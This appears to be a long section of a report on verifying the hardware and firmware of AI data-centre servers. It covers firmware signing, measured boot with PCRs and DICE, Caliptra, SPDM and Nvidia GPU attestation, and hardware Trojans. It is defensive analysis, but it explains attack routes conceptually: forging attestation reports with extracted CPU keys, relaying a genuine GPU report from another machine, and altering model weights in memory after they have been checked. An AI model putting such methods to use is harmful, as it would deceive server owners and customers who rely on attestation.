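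Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes a flaw that an incomplete fix for an earlier one had left open. An attacker who persuaded an administrator to install a malicious image would have complete control of the BMC, even after a restart, and gain access to the main operating system. In MITRE's official record of the earlier flaw, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as total.

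Firmware for the controllers in Arm's Mali GPUs typically goes unchecked. *FAARM* proposes that the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, check the vendor's signature and the version number before copying the firmware into the controller's memory. The monitor then locks that memory so that a compromised driver can't replace the firmware after the check.

In 100 runs of a prototype, hashing the firmware and checking the signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average, and locking took another 0.22. The total of 1.56 milliseconds is under 2% of a typical GPU start-up time of more than 100 milliseconds. The prototype also blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 to load an old version.

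These results come from a software emulation on Google's Colab service, so they are weak evidence about real hardware. The emulation tested the logic of the checks but not whether a physical Mali GPU can lock its memory. The published procedure also appears to contain a mistake. It accepts only versions higher than the last accepted one, but the GPU loads its firmware again at each start, so the procedure would reject the same firmware at the second start. Caliptra avoids this by rejecting only lower versions.

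### When the signer is the adversary

At distrust level 5, the vendor itself may sign a malicious build. If the chip requires only the vendor's signature, revocation and version counters don't help, because the vendor can sign the build with a current key and give it a high version number.

A locked owner key removes much of this power. The owner can keep its accelerators on a version it has reviewed and refuse everything else. But when the vendor releases a fix for a serious flaw, the owner must either keep the flaw or install new code from a company it distrusts. If the source is public and the build is reproducible, reviewers can focus on the changed lines. If the source is closed, the owner can still refuse the update but has little basis for deciding whether to.

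The vendor also designed the part of the chip that enforces the veto. The read-only code in that part could accept a second, secret owner key while the chip reported normal operation. The vendor may also have an override key and debug access, and it can sign any older release that the owner's settings still allow. The owner can request that the override be disabled and can raise the version counter, but has to trust the chip to enforce both settings.

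Dual signing is mainly useful against a vendor that turns hostile, or comes under government pressure, after making the chip. A vendor that planned an attack from the beginning could have built it into the circuits, which firmware signatures don't cover.

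## Measuring each stage of the boot

Signature checks limit which firmware a chip can run, but they don't show an outsider which firmware it ran. An owner whose accelerators accept both release B and release C needs a record of which one each accelerator started. Measured boot provides that record by hashing each stage's firmware, as long as the chip keeps the hashes where later code can't change them. The chip can add each hash to a special register or mix it into a secret that it passes to the next stage.

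### Extending a register

A platform configuration register (PCR) is a small store that software can't simply overwrite. Software can only extend it, which replaces the value as follows:

new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses three-digit numbers and replaces the hash with a toy rule. The rule multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a chip's read-only code starts a loader (measurement 214), the loader starts the main firmware (350), and the main firmware starts the operating system (601). An attacker then replaces the main firmware with an altered version whose measurement is 926.

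| Step | Register, approved firmware | Register, altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | 000 | 000 |
| Read-only code measures the loader (214) | 214 | 214 |
| Loader measures the main firmware (350 or 926) | 848 | 424 |
| Main firmware measures the operating system (601) | 537 | 569 |

In the third row, for example, 7 × 214 + 350 = 1,848, which leaves 848. The loader and the operating system are the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each step uses the result of the one before.

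A verifier can tell from the final value that something changed, but not what. The machine therefore also keeps a log of the individual measurements, and the verifier repeats the arithmetic on the log to check that the result matches the register. If an attacker changed 926 to 350 in the log, the verifier would calculate 537, but the register would contain 569. CHIPS Alliance points out that the log therefore needs no protection of its own.

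The register's final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the chip had started the operating system before the main firmware, the register would have ended at 043. A rule that added the measurements would give 1,165 in either order. The order could matter for security, for instance if the main firmware is supposed to lock some memory before the operating system starts.

The loader records 926 before the altered firmware runs, so the firmware can't prevent it. But the firmware can add further measurements, and the toy rule is weak enough that one of these can hide the change. Extending the register with 880 would change 424 back to 848, and the boot would then end at the approved value of 537. Caliptra's registers use a 384-bit hash, so finding a suitable number would take about 2³⁸⁴ attempts. The register must also be locked against clearing. Otherwise, the altered firmware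 could reset it to zero and enter the approved measurements in order.

But the altered firmware can falsify the measurements of anything that starts after it. It measures the operating system, so it could start a malicious one and still record 601. A verifier should therefore read the log from the beginning and ignore every entry after the first program it doesn't trust.

### Deriving a new secret at each stage

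The other method is called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, and comes from the Trusted Computing Group. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in many of the details that the standard leaves open. In simplified form, each stage calculates:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of the next stage)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation that produces a new secret from an old one and some other data. The first secret is the chip's unique device secret (UDS). Using the toy rule again, a chip whose UDS is 52 would produce these secrets:

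| Secret given to | Approved firmware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | 578 | 578 |
| Main firmware | 396 | 972 |
| Operating system | 373 | 405 |

These values are calculated with the same arithmetic as the register's, but they stay secret and differ from chip to chip. A chip with a different UDS would derive different secrets from the same three programs.

Nobody outside the chip sees the secrets, so the verifier relies on keys and certificates. The loader derives a key pair from the main firmware's secret and signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the firmware's hash. It then destroys its own secret, or locks it away, and starts the firmware. The altered firmware receives 972 and a certificate that lists 926. To sign as the approved firmware, it would need 396, and to calculate 396 it would need the loader's secret, 578. (The toy rule can be run backwards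 from 972 to 578, but a real KDF can't.)

This protection fails if a later program can still use an earlier stage's secret. Google therefore forbids a stage from offering the programs it starts a service that uses its secret. An operating system kernel keeps running after it starts other programs, so it has to keep protecting its secret from them.

DICE secrets can also seal stored data, which means encrypting it so that only the same device in the same state can read it. If the secret changed with every firmware update, the data would become unreadable after each one, so Google defines a separate sealing secret that is derived without using the code or most of the configuration.

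Caliptra also has keys that depend on the firmware's security version. Firmware at version 6 can calculate the key for version 5, but not the reverse. An attacker who reinstalled version 5 therefore couldn't use it to read data encrypted under the version 6 key.

### Caliptra's boot

Caliptra uses both methods. CHIPS Alliance specifies a cold start that goes roughly as follows:

1. The power comes on with all 32 of Caliptra's registers empty. Caliptra's read-only code starts, as does the read-only code that boots the rest of the chip.
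2. Caliptra derives the factory key and the owner-site key, then clears the fuse values from its working registers.
3. It accepts up to eight measurements from the rest of the chip.
4. It receives its own firmware and checks the signatures and hashes.
5. It extends registers 0 and 1 with the chip's security settings, the vendor's and owner's keys, and the hash of the first firmware program.
6. It combines register 0 with the owner-site secret to derive a new secret and key pair. It signs a certificate for the new key with the owner-site key and runs the first program.
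7. The first program measures the main firmware into registers 2 and 3, derives the next secret and certificate, and runs the main firmware. It doesn't pass on its own secret.
8. The main firmware accepts further measurements from the rest of the chip and provides signed reports.

The measurements in step 3 are needed because other parts of the chip may have to load something before Caliptra's firmware is ready, such as code that sets the chip's clocks or small corrections stored in the fuses. The rest of the chip must send Caliptra a measurement of anything security-relevant that it loads this early.

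Caliptra's read-only code has room for only eight of these measurements. If the chip needs a ninth, CHIPS Alliance requires attestation to be disabled until the next cold start, and the specification for the read-only code treats the ninth as a fatal error. This is safer than dropping the extra measurement, which would leave an incomplete record that looked complete. Malicious code could send too many measurements to stop the chip from attesting, but this would not produce a false report.

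The settings in step 5 include the chip's manufacturing state, whether debugging is enabled, and whether the fuses disable the firmware rollback check. If two accelerators run identical firmware but one has its debug port open, their register 0 values differ. The accelerator with the open port therefore derives a different secret and key than it would with the port closed, and its certificate carries a debug flag. A verifier that compared only the firmware hashes would miss the difference.

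CHIPS Alliance's main specification lists ten one-byte settings, but its specification for the read-only code lists nine. A verifier that recalculates register 0 needs the exact list for the chip it is checking, because one extra byte would make every healthy accelerator fail.

### Updates without a restart

Caliptra supports live firmware updates, which would make a record of the boot alone out of date, so it keeps two kinds of register. Registers 0 and 2 describe the current firmware, and registers 1 and 3 accumulate every version since the last cold start.

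In an example from CHIPS Alliance, firmware version B is known to be bad. One device updates from A to B to C, and another updates directly from A to C. Both started with A and now run C, so they have the same boot version and the same current version. But B could have done damage that C inherited, and only the accumulated value in register 3 shows which device ran B.

Version B can't remove its measurement from register 3, because the first firmware program measured B before running it, and an update can't replace that first program. But B could have changed the measurements that Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory for other parts of the chip, so a cautious owner would distrust those too and restart the machine.

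Other components get a similar history and a restart counter. Suppose a component starts with firmware A, restarts once with A, restarts into firmware B and then restarts twice more. The counter reads 4, and the log needs only two entries: A at count 0 and B at count 2. From the counter and the log, a verifier can work out that the full sequence was A, A, B, B, B and recalculate the accumulated measurement.

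### What the record has to cover

Identical code can behave very differently with different settings or under someone else's control. Google's DICE profile therefore has five inputs for each stage:

| Input | What it describes | Example of a change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program about to run | An altered main firmware |
| Configuration | Security settings and the state of the chip | A disabled memory protection |
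| Authority | The keys that the chip accepts for signed code | A different owner's key |
| Mode | Not configured, normal, debug or recovery | An open debug port |
| Hidden | An optional value that no certificate contains | A new secret after a change of owner |

Some programs are too large to hash in full before they start. Google allows the chip to record a single hash that summarises a tree of smaller ones and to check each piece of the program as it loads. The record is reliable only if those checks continue after the boot finishes.

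The record also has to cover every processor that runs firmware. In Google's machines, separate roots of trust may measure what starts on the main processor and what starts on a network card. Google recommends that each root of trust measure the first changeable code on its processor, and that later code be measured before it runs. One of Nvidia's current servers has 21 components with firmware, so a complete record of the GPUs alone would omit most of those components.

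Gaps in measurement often appear where one component's responsibility ends and another's begins. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its boot firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Nvidia's attestation doesn't directly check the driver, which runs on the main processor. An owner who sees "driver" in a list of GPU measurements could wrongly assume that the GPU has measured the driver. The main processor's record has to include it.

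The BMC is another likely gap, because a server can have an approved record for its main processor and every GPU while its BMC runs malicious firmware. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* claims that a backdoor in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers could control all the software on the server, including AI models and their training data. Eclypsium sells a product that checks such firmware, but NVIDIA's own researchers also found that they could write to a server's boot memory from a BMC.

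A gap can occur even inside a chip that contains Caliptra, because Caliptra depends on a signal from the surrounding chip to detect whether debugging is open. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to enter an insecure state, with its secrets cleared, whenever the rest of the chip enters a debug state. If the vendor wired that signal incorrectly, Caliptra could report that the chip was locked while someone was debugging the processors around it.

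Model files can also go unmeasured. Software on the main processor can hash a model as it loads, but Nvidia's GPUDirect technology can move the model from storage into GPU memory without passing it through the main processor. The model is then measured only if the GPU hashes it.

### The Eclypsium and Nvidia demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium and Nvidia gave a demonstration using a model that had already passed its normal checks. The report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), explains that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, become part of a running system once they are in memory. A component with enough privileges can then alter them. The report calls the resulting difference between the checked file and the running model an "integrity gap".

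In one example, the researchers altered the weights. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*, reports for CNN that such attacks can make chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers. The file on the drive could remain unchanged, so hashing it again would not detect the alteration.

An attacker could gain this kind of access through software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors or input/output devices, according to the report described in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026). The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. The report also warns of changes subtler than obviously wrong answers, such as biasing a model that writes software towards a particular insecure pattern. A user might not notice this for a long time.

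Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings. Eclypsium (2025) describes its product as continuous monitoring and hardening for AI data centres, and announced that it had joined Nvidia's startup programme. The demonstration is good evidence that an attacker with privileged access can change a model's answers. This isn't surprising, since that access includes the memory that holds the weights. The demonstration provides no evidence about how often attackers gain such access or whether Eclypsium's product would stop them.

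A boot record might have revealed the attack, depending on how the attacker gained control:

| Route to control | Boot record | Hash of the model file at loading |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing firmware or the operating system kernel before start-up | Contains an unfamiliar hash, if something measures that stage | Matches |
| Exploiting a flaw in approved code while it runs | Matches | Matches |
| Replacing firmware on a part that nothing measures | Matches | Matches |

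Measured boot would therefore have helped in only one of the three cases. It would at least have ruled out some of the most persistent attacks, since malicious firmware can survive a restart and a reinstallation of the operating system. The hash of the model file would match in all three cases, because the attacker changes the weights after the check.

The University of Toronto bit-flip attack is independent evidence that a very small change in memory is enough to compromise a model. *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that the bit was in the exponent of a weight, the part of the number that sets its scale. In a common 16-bit format, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. The attack used electrical interference between memory cells and replaced no firmware, so it would not have changed any boot measurement.

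### When the first code lies

Both methods start with read-only code that nothing measures. Suppose this code is malicious and starts a malicious loader whose real measurement is 555. The read-only code can still extend the register with 214, the approved value. With DICE, it can give the loader the secret 578 and sign a certificate that lists 214. The loader can then do the same for the main firmware. The verifier receives a record that lists only approved measurements and has genuine signatures, because the malicious code has access to the chip's real UDS.

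Changing read-only code means changing the silicon, so carriers, assemblers and test firms can't normally do it. This makes measured boot a strong defence at distrust levels 1 to 3, provided nobody has copied the chip's secrets. At level 4, the foundry could have put different read-only code in the chip, and at level 5, the designer could have written malicious code. Publishing the code helps reviewers check what the designer intended, but somebody would still have to inspect the silicon to confirm that the chip contains it.

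Accidental bugs in the first code can have the same effect. The 2023 audit found a hashing flaw in Caliptra, which its developers later fixed, that could have caused it to record approved firmware that never ran.

A verifier has to trust other code besides the first code that runs. When a chip uses only Caliptra's core, the rest of the chip measures its own early firmware and sends the result to Caliptra. If the sender reports the hash of an approved file but runs a different one, Caliptra will store and sign the false measurement. CHIPS Alliance lists this as a threat, along with changes to measurements in transit to Caliptra, but leaves the entry for countermeasures blank.

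In the full Caliptra 2.1 subsystem, fewer components can misreport their own code because Caliptra itself authenticates the firmware of the controller that starts the rest of the chip. That controller then loads the remaining firmware and submits each piece to Caliptra for authorisation. But the verifier has to trust Caliptra's read-only code, the controller's read-only code and the circuits that connect them.

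### After the boot

Even a complete and accurate boot record describes only what the machine loaded. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the main firmware an hour later, the register still contains 537. An approved measurement therefore shows that the machine started with the expected code, but the owner needs other evidence that this code still controls the machine.

The record can still show whether a machine is open to some later attacks. Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two research teams used bit flips in the memory of Nvidia graphics cards to take full control of the host machine. The attack worked only with the IOMMU off, which was the default setting. The IOMMU is a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. No boot measurement would record the bit flips, but a measured configuration could show that the IOMMU was off, and the owner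 could refuse to use the machine until someone turned the IOMMU on.

Restarting the machine also limits how long an attacker can stay hidden. An attack that exists only in memory disappears when the power goes off. To survive, it has to change something in permanent storage, and if measured boot covers that part, the next boot record will include an unfamiliar hash. Restarting a server every week therefore gives its owner a regular chance to find persistent changes, although the attacker may break in again through the same flaw.

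Detecting an attack on a running machine requires separate checks. The security company Invary describes a framework that divides the evidence into three layers: the hardware and firmware, the software files, and the behaviour of the running system. The third layer includes the integrity of the kernel, the activity of running programs and the network traffic. Measured boot mainly provides evidence for the first two layers.

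A running system is harder to measure because much of its memory is supposed to change. Training changes a model's weights constantly, so they have no fixed reference value. When a model is only answering questions, its weights normally stay the same, and the GPU could hash them again every few minutes. But an attacker could change the weights between checks and restore them before the next one. An attacker who controls the hashing code can also make it return the old hash.

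## Checking a server's attestation report

A boot record is useful to a distant owner only after somebody has checked it. The verifier that does this can be a program in the owner's data centre or an online service. Its procedure is the same either way:

1. It sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The device returns a signed report containing the nonce and its measurements.
3. The verifier follows the certificates from the key that signed the report up to a root certificate it already holds.
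4. It checks whether anyone has revoked those certificates.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values.
6. It applies the owner's own rules, such as rejecting any chip with an open debug port.
7. It accepts or refuses the machine.

The nonce prevents replays. Suppose a server starts approved firmware in March and reports its register value. Without a nonce, an intruder could save that report, install altered firmware in April and send the March report again. The nonce lets the verifier detect this, because the March report would contain the wrong one.

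Rejecting a server's attestation report should limit what the server can do. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* describes data-centre management software that withholds the certificates a rejected server needs to communicate with the management system. The server tries again every minute for up to ten years. In the meantime, the owner can reinstall the server's firmware, restart it and, if it still fails, inspect the hardware.

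### SPDM

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) gives components from different makers a common way to report. The industry association DMTF published the latest version, 1.4.0, in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

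One side, the requester, sends commands, and the component answers them:

| Command | What the component returns |
|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | The SPDM versions it supports |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | The functions it supports, such as signing measurements |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | The hash and signature methods to use |
| GET_DIGESTS | Hashes of its certificate chains, so the requester can skip a chain it already has |
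| GET_CERTIFICATE | A certificate chain |
| CHALLENGE | A signature that covers the requester's nonce and proves the component has the private key |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | Its measurements, with a signature if the requester asks for one |

Makers don't all use the same version of SPDM. NVIDIA (2025) describes collecting measurements from its network devices with SPDM 1.1, while the open firmware specification OpenPRoT requires at least 1.2. A requester that supported only 1.2 and later couldn't get measurements from a device that supported only 1.1.

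The verifier often has to reach a component through another part of the server. For example, NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* covers reports that pass through the management controller of a DPU, a network card with its own processors. A malicious controller could withhold a report, but it couldn't alter one without invalidating the signature. It could also forward the verifier's commands to a different chip and return that chip's genuine answers. The verifier would detect this only if it already knew which key to expect.

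### Inside an Nvidia data-centre GPU

Attestation on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs is part of confidential computing, which is supposed to let customers use a rented server without trusting the company that runs it. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host's software can't read it. The virtual machine exchanges encrypted data with the GPU.

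Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University studied this system on Nvidia's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Much of the design is secret, so they intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU and compared them with Nvidia's patents. They identified three security processors:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the next processor's firmware.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the driver.
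- The Secure Processor (SEC2) appears to produce the attestation report. It alone can read the GPU's fused identity key.

On some boards, an external security chip starts before all three. Both this chip and the FSP's read-only code check the FSP's firmware. The driver then puts the GSP's firmware in unprotected host memory, and the FSP copies it and checks Nvidia's signature. If the GSP's firmware passes, it verifies and loads a larger program, which runs on the GSP.

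It is unclear which processor handles attestation, because an Nvidia talk assigned it to the FSP, but the company's patents assign it to SEC2. A verifier has to trust both processors either way, but an auditor would need to know which code to examine. The driver's code suggests that in Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, SEC2 can start the GSP. Nvidia seems to be moving early security tasks to SEC2.

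### Where the verifier takes Nvidia's word

The GPU derives its report-signing key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The GPU supplies the certificates for this key and its identity key, and the driver supplies the three certificates above them in the chain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, then uses Nvidia's online service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

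The report contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download two files of reference values from Nvidia. It checks the files' signatures and compares the reference values with the measurements in the report. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work.

The verifier uses the reported firmware version to choose which reference files to download, so old firmware with a known flaw could still match its reference values unless Nvidia had withdrawn them. Owners therefore need their own rule about the oldest version they will accept.

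The verifier relies on Nvidia at six points:

| What the verifier accepts from Nvidia | What the owner can do instead |
|---|---|
| Only genuine GPUs have certified keys | List the GPUs it bought, though Nvidia still certifies their keys |
| The revocation service gives correct answers | Add its own list of banned GPUs |
| The read-only code measures firmware honestly | Nothing, using reports alone |
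| The signed firmware is safe | Little, while the source is closed |
| The reference values describe safe firmware | Save copies and look for changes; independent builders would need the source |
| The verdict is correct, if Nvidia's online verifier makes it | Run the verifier itself |

Even if Nvidia is honest, a passing report doesn't show that the GPU's protections work as intended. Researchers tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control registers from the host. With confidential computing on, 1,042 still returned data, and Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do. The host could also see and change some unencrypted information about commands to the GSP, which might let it reorder, repeat or omit commands. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

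### Combining the CPU and GPU reports

A GPU report doesn't cover the software that sends the GPU its work, so a customer also needs a report from the CPU. Intel (2026) describes how its attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, combines the two:

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects a report from the CPU and one from each GPU, up to a maximum of eight GPUs.
2. Intel's service checks the CPU report and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's verification service.
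3. Nvidia's service compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a signed result.
4. Intel's service checks that signature and puts both results in one signed token.

The customer gets a single token, but each company has checked only its own chips. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token. Intel can use a local copy of Nvidia's verifier instead, but the local copy still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation information.

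Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs. It lists each GPU's identifier and firmware versions, and shows that debugging is off, secure boot is on and the measurements match. The GPUs' certificates are valid until the end of 9999, but the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027, so Nvidia will have to renew them. The GPU results don't identify the server that contains the GPUs.

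As of June 2026, Intel listed support for the H100's generation and for Blackwell, but not for Rubin, which follows Blackwell. It said that GPUs it hadn't validated might also work. A buyer of Rubin servers should therefore confirm that its chosen verifier supports them.

### Adding the host's boot record

An owner who runs the servers also needs to know how each host started. Nvidia's infrastructure controller, the management software that withholds certificates from failing servers, gets this information from the server's TPM. A new server boots a small inspection program, and the controller sends the program a challenge that it can solve only with the TPM. The program sends back the solution and the boot measurements. The controller repeats the check whenever a customer returns the server.

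NVIDIA calls its approach to reference values "trust on first use". The controller initially treats a server as uncompromised, and an administrator can approve the server's measurements as the reference values for later checks. Servers of the same model and BIOS version can share approved values.

Suppose a carrier altered one server in a delivery of 100. The server's measurements wouldn't match those of the other 99, so the controller would refuse it, unless it was the first one approved or the owner had switched on automatic approval. If the assembler had altered all 100, they would match each other and the controller would accept them. This method therefore gives some protection at distrust level 1 but little at level 2.

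An administrator who approves a server's record in full can approve poor settings. In NVIDIA's example record, from a Dell server, secure boot and a protection against devices reading memory directly are both turned off. If an administrator approved all of this record, the controller would treat those settings as normal.

The record covers only the UEFI boot path, and the controller can't check DPUs this way because they have no TPM. The owner has to collect SPDM reports from DPUs and other components separately. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes flaws disclosed in 2026 that could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify a TPM's attestation keys, and recommends firmware updates.

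### False alarms after updates

A legitimate update changes measurements, as an attack does. In Nvidia's controller, a BIOS update gives the server a new profile. That profile may have no approved values, in which case the server fails attestation until somebody approves values for it. A new GPU driver usually comes with new GSP firmware, so the GPU's measurements can change as well.

Suppose an owner updates 1,000 servers, after which 999 report a measurement of 611 and one reports 804. All 1,000 fail the check because the reference value is still 537, the measurement from before the update. An administrator who is used to false alarms might approve all the new values, including 804. Grouping the failures by value would make the server that reported 804 easy to find.

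Grouping doesn't help if somebody tampered with the update itself, because every server would then report the same wrong value. It is safer to get the new reference value from the supplier or an independent builder before installing the update. The owner can accept both the old and new values during the update, then remove the old one so that any server that returns to the old firmware fails the check.

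NVIDIA advises administrators to study past reports and monitor only the registers that are stable enough. This reduces false alarms but can leave important changes unchecked. One of its example rules, which NVIDIA says to use with caution, automatically approves all machines and saves only registers 0, 3, 5 and 6. On the Dell server, registers 3 and 6 contained only a marker. The boot programs, secure boot settings and kernel were recorded in registers 4, 7 and 11, which the example leaves out.

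A server can also fail the check because its owner hasn't installed an update. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that when Intel releases a security fix for its confidential computing components, everyone involved has to deploy it before attestation can reflect the change. A verifier that requires the fix would reject servers that are merely out of date.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that a computer could pass these checks while running its work without protection. The attack requires physical access to a server and equipment that observes the traffic between its CPU and memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand parts.

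Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that were fully up to date and had Intel's trusted status. With these keys, they could sign CPU reports describing protections that were not in place. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. This let them run two applications unprotected, one of them an interface for a language model, while passing Nvidia's attestation. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

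The weakness comes from a tradeoff in how the CPUs encrypt memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes. The server design covers up to a terabyte, but it can encrypt the same data to the same result each time, which reveals information to someone watching the memory traffic.

### A genuine report from another machine

A genuine GPU produced the report, but the customer wrongly assumed that this GPU was in the computer doing the work.

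Suppose a customer rents server A and sends it a nonce. A's operator passes the nonce to server B, which contains a genuine H100 with approved firmware. B's GPU signs a fresh report, and A returns it to the customer. The nonce, signature, certificates and measurements are correct, but the customer's data goes to A, which may have no protected GPU.

Nvidia's design normally prevents this through the confidential virtual machine. The driver in that machine negotiates encryption keys directly with the GPU, and the CPU's report lets the customer confirm that the machine started with approved software. The researchers told SecurityWeek that these virtual machines are the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. An attacker who can forge the CPU report can replace the machine with other software and supply a GPU report from anywhere.

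SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None of them stopped an attacker from redirecting the connection to a compromised machine. The flaw affected several services, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

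An owner can reduce the risk by keeping its own register of device keys that also records which server contains each GPU. A report from a GPU in another building would then fail the check.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that cloud customers take similar measures, either accepting only particular CPUs in secure locations or demanding evidence that the server is in a trusted cloud. These measures make it harder to substitute a machine, but they don't protect against someone who has already extracted an approved CPU's key, since a report forged with that key would match the list of approved CPUs.

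### Attacks that the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and treats these physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and says that AMD therefore plans no mitigations.

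This position is reasonable for a company that guards its own servers and trusts the people who delivered them. It fits less well with confidential computing, which is meant to protect customers from the server's operator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's threat model as including physical access to the host, but Nvidia's system depends on CPUs whose makers exclude some physical attacks from theirs.

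At distrust level 1, the exclusion is a serious gap, because carriers and resellers have physical access to the server before its owner does. A reseller could, in principle, run the server, extract the CPU's attestation key and then deliver the server unaltered, so an inspection would find nothing. If the key remained valid, the reseller could later forge reports from that CPU.

An attacker can also leave equipment inside the server. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small circuit board, with $159 of parts, that drops some writes to memory, so the CPU keeps using old data. On servers with Intel TDX, which protects confidential virtual machines, they could start a backdoored virtual machine and get a validly signed report containing the measurement of an approved one. They list tampering during transit or provisioning as one way to install the board.

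A carrier who installed it would also need to control the server's software, a requirement explained in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The carrier could work with a dishonest cloud operator or break into the server later. At level 2, the assembler has an easier route because it also supplies the BMC and much of the firmware.

An owner who opens the server has a good chance of spotting an extra board between the processor and a memory module, but a tampered module would be harder to recognise. Battering RAM is a related attack on older memory, and SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers warned about tampering with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

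Controlling physical access doesn't prevent every forged report. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, the counterpart to Intel TDX. A malicious host could use it to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

### Fixes by late 2026

No update has removed the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption in current CPUs. The researchers therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

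Some newer Intel processors have a stronger memory protection mode, which Intel (2025) recommends as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In the DDRop experiments, this mode would have prevented an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines. The attacker could still forge an attestation report for their own virtual machine, though, and a customer who trusted it might send data to a machine with a backdoor.

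A different physical attack could let someone run code on the security processor in AMD's CPUs. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes this attack as outside the threat model too, but AMD released firmware fixes for it between November 2025 and April 2026. A vendor may therefore fix a physical attack even if its threat model excludes such attacks.

Other changes make it harder to pass off one machine as another. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to verify a server's location or accept only listed CPUs. Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says a platform owner can identify the platforms it controls by their certificates. SC Media reports that an IETF working group is addressing redirected connections by adding formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's design, to its standards work.

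Intel is also developing trusted I/O, which connects devices such as GPUs more directly to confidential virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that it would concentrate on TDX, add trusted I/O, and retire SGX, an older feature for protecting individual programs. Intel (2025) issued guidance for low-severity flaws in an earlier implementation, TDX Connect. Trusted I/O could tie a GPU more closely to the CPU beside it, but a remote customer would still learn about that connection from the CPU's report, which an attacker with the CPU's signing key could forge.

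## Inspecting the silicon

Every check described so far depends on the foundry having built the root of trust as designed. Signatures, certificates and measurements all come from circuits inside the chip. Someone who altered those circuits could make the chip accept unsigned firmware, leak its unique device secret (UDS) or sign false reports, and a verifier would not detect it. An owner who distrusts the foundry therefore needs evidence about the silicon itself.

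A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It often has a trigger and does nothing until a rare event occurs. For example, a Trojan could switch off signature checks when a particular 64-bit number arrives over the network. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Ordinary electrical tests are cheap and catch some Trojans, but they would probably miss this one. Updates can't remove a Trojan because they don't change the circuits.

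### Matching the layout and trusting the design

Engineers describe a chip's logic in code. Software turns the code into a list of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates, and the connections between them. It then arranges the cells and wires into a layout, the geometric patterns that the foundry prints on the silicon. A Trojan can enter at any stage, and different comparisons are needed to find it:

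| Comparison | Tampering it could reveal | Needed from |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon with layout | Changes by the foundry, or by someone who altered the files on their way there | Level 4 |
| Layout with circuit code | A backdoor added by the designer's layout staff or software | Level 5 |
| Circuit code with intended behaviour | A backdoor written into the design | Level 5 |

The first comparison isn't enough at distrust level 5, because a chip with a backdoor in its design would match its layout perfectly.

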